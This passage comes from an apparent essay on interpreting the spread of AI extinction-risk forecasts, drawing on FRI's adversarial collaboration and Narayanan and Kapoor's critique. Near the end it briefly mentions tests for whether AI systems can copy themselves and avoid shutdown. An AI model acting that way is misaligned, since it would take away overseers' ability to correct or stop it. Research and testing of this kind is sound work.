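| Share of evidence each forecaster sees | Average individual uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.234 | 0.014 |
| 30% | 0.202 | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.167 | 0.043 |
| 70% | 0.127 | 0.042 |
| 90% | 0.072 | 0.028 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

As forecasters learn more, their individual uncertainty falls steadily, but their disagreement rises until they see a little over half of the evidence and then falls. In the first three rows, the panel with the widest spread is also the best informed, so a reader who treated the spread as a sign of ignorance would rank the panels in the wrong order.

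Satopää and colleagues use the model to explain why analysts often get better results by "extremizing" a panel's average, which means moving it toward 0 or 100 percent, whichever is nearer. The less the forecasters' evidence overlaps, the more this helps. But their model assumes a starting probability of 50 percent, and for AI extinction the right adjustment depends heavily on that starting probability.

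Suppose two people each start with a 1 percent estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, then find separate evidence that raises it to 10 percent. Each piece of evidence moves the odds from 1:99 to 1:9, multiplying them by 11. Together, the two pieces multiply the original odds by 121, to 121:99, or 55 percent. If both people had started at 50 percent and come down to 10, combining their evidence would give about 1 percent. If they had both read the same article, the combined estimate would stay at 10 percent. Both people say 10 percent in all three cases, so the spread is zero in each.

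The adversarial collaboration provides some evidence on whether this model fits the AI debate. In the model, forecasters start from the same beliefs, so they should agree once they have shared everything they know. Over eight weeks of reading, writing and talking, the skeptics worked a median of 80 hours and the concerned participants 31. FRI found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Yet the skeptics' median estimate only moved from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 percent. Some of that movement had nothing to do with the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

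Unshared evidence and carelessness therefore probably explain little of that gap. The two groups seem to have started from different assumptions about the world. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

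Readers could still learn some of the questions that divided the skeptical and concerned forecasters. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent among the skeptics and 88 percent among the concerned. But the concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the skeptics expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A policymaker could learn more from these differences than from the average of the two groups' risk estimates, which is about 10 percent and not close to either group's median.

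### The case that the estimates are too unreliable

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue that no estimate of extinction risk from AI is reliable enough to guide policy. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate and reject all three.

One way to estimate a risk is to use past cases, as a car insurer can do with the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters have compared AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these comparisons provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

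A tested theory could take the place of past cases. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable model exists for AI, where the main unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it.

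Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when forecasters rely on personal judgment, a good track record on ordinary questions does not show skill at estimating very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event and another who does the same but says 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that, if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, it would take around a hundred million forecasts before the first forecaster was 95 percent likely to have the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion if the score used squared errors instead.

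These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, so chance differences between the events outweigh the difference between the forecasters. If both predicted the same events, a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 would be enough. If all the events had true probabilities below 1 percent, about 1,000 would be enough. Larger overestimates are easier to detect. If someone gave 300 independent events a 1 percent chance each and the forecasts were right, about three should happen, and there would be only a 5 percent chance that none did. Overestimates of rare risks can therefore be detected, though less easily than ordinary mistakes. The 2022 tournament, with 38 resolved questions of all kinds, was far too small to do this. Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection would also still apply: a forecaster with a good record on rare events such as asteroid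 impacts may not be good at forecasting AI risks.

They also think the estimates are probably too high, partly because of selection and partly because of logarithmic scoring. Under that rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who gives 1 percent to something that doesn't happen loses almost nothing. Someone unsure whether the risk is 0.01 or 1 percent therefore has a reason to report the higher figure. They accept that there may also be reasons for underestimates, but find them less persuasive. Averaging the estimates would not remove a bias that the forecasters share.

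The press has raised similar doubts. Axios says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, recently put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) mocks the habit of making up a number when a question is too complicated to think through.

In a 2026 preface to the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection, saying that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good. Narayanan advises FRI's expert panel and considers it extremely valuable. They support forecasts of AI capabilities and economic effects, where a track record can show which forecasters are skilled, though they warn that milestones such as human-level AI are hard to define well.

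### Each side's best reply

People who use the estimates can reply that policymakers have to judge the risk anyway. One reader of the original essay made this point about its conclusion that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor could know that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably. Even without a number, a government that does nothing is acting as if the risk were small.

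Whether the spread matters also depends as much on the decision as on the forecasts. Imprecise estimates can still be useful if the same policy makes sense across the whole range. A skeptic in the adversarial collaboration said that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. In that study, both groups' median forecasts would justify a measure worth taking at any risk above 0.1 percent, but only one group's would justify a measure that requires a risk above 5 percent.

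Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that small errors matter when billions of lives are at risk. Even a 1 percent chance then seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, so mistaking a 0.01 percent risk for a 1 percent risk could greatly change a government's response. They argue that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that those who call for such limits have to justify their numbers. They say governments should instead adopt policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader replied that policies should also do some good if the risk is high, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not require.

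Both sides have a point, but the spread of estimates does less to settle this dispute than it seems to. Narayanan and Kapoor present the wide range as a sign that the numbers are guesses, yet the range would look the same if a few forecasters were well informed and the rest were not. Close agreement would not make the estimates reliable either, as Narayanan and Kapoor's remarks about anchoring imply. Their argument depends much more on the lack of past cases, tested theories and relevant track records. A reader can accept that argument and still learn from the disagreement which assumptions matter most. That conclusion comes from the algebra and the AI studies, not from the economic research on forecaster disagreement.

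### What a survey would have to collect

The spread of AI risk estimates is hard to interpret partly because most surveys collect a single number from each person. More detailed answers would show how much of the spread comes from noise, different evidence or different views of the world.

When forecasters give ranges for a quantity such as a date, a reader can separate each forecaster's uncertainty from the disagreement between them, as with density forecasts of inflation. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* gives the ranges that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put on the arrival of superintelligence. Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles are 2027 and 2195, and Lifland's are 2028 and 2165. The two agree closely, but each is extremely unsure, and a reader could not have seen that uncertainty from their single best guesses.

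A range around a probability can show how much a person expects to change their mind. Of two people who say 10 percent, one may expect to give about the same answer in 2030, while the other expects to say either 1 or 19. Further research is worth more to the second person. A person's estimate can also depend heavily on whether the survey asks for a mean or a median. Someone who finds 0.1, 1 and 10 percent equally plausible has a mean of 3.7 percent and a median of 1 percent.

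Conditional forecasts help to show what forecasters disagree about, as they did in Karger and colleagues' study of economic growth. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now asks its panel for conditional forecasts of catastrophe, which it defines as the death of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. In FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10 percent if it is rapid.

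Two people who shared these median views would therefore differ at most fivefold, even if one were certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress. That difference is far too small to explain a hundredfold spread in estimates of extinction risk. Most of such a spread probably reflects different views about how dangerous a given level of AI would be, although the two questions concern different events and medians can hide a lot of variation.

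Asking participants the same question again within days would expose careless mistakes. The two rounds of the Forecasting Research Institute's technology question were nine months apart, which is too long for this purpose because new AI systems came out in between and participants had good reasons to change their minds. Repetition is easier with AI forecasters. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard on which several AI models estimate catastrophic risks every week, with conditional forecasts and short explanations. The weekly estimates can show how steady each model's answers are. But agreement among the models would be weaker evidence than agreement among independent people, because the models' training texts overlap.

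Readers need forecasters' written reasons, not just their probabilities, to judge whether the forecasters are relying on the same evidence. The panel's optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress would raise the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the threshold of 10 percent of the population, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. This disagreement is more specific than a gap between two probabilities, and history or policy research might help resolve it.

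Near-term questions can test some of these views. In the same survey, respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public. People could compare these forecasts with what happened after such an event, but not after extinction.

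A near-term result is only useful for judging extinction risk if people would change their estimates because of it, so a survey should ask them in advance how they would do so. FRI gives an example of someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent and gives some event a 20 percent chance of happening by 2030. If the event happens, this person's estimate will fall to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7 percent. (The two must average 25 percent when weighted by their chances, and they do.)

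The collaboration's participants searched for questions of this kind and found none that would bring the two sides much closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI systems have dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. On average, the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the questions resolve in 2030, and FRI leaves open how much the results should change anyone's estimate for 2100. But if participants have recorded how they would respond to each result, readers can later check whether their estimates follow the evidence.
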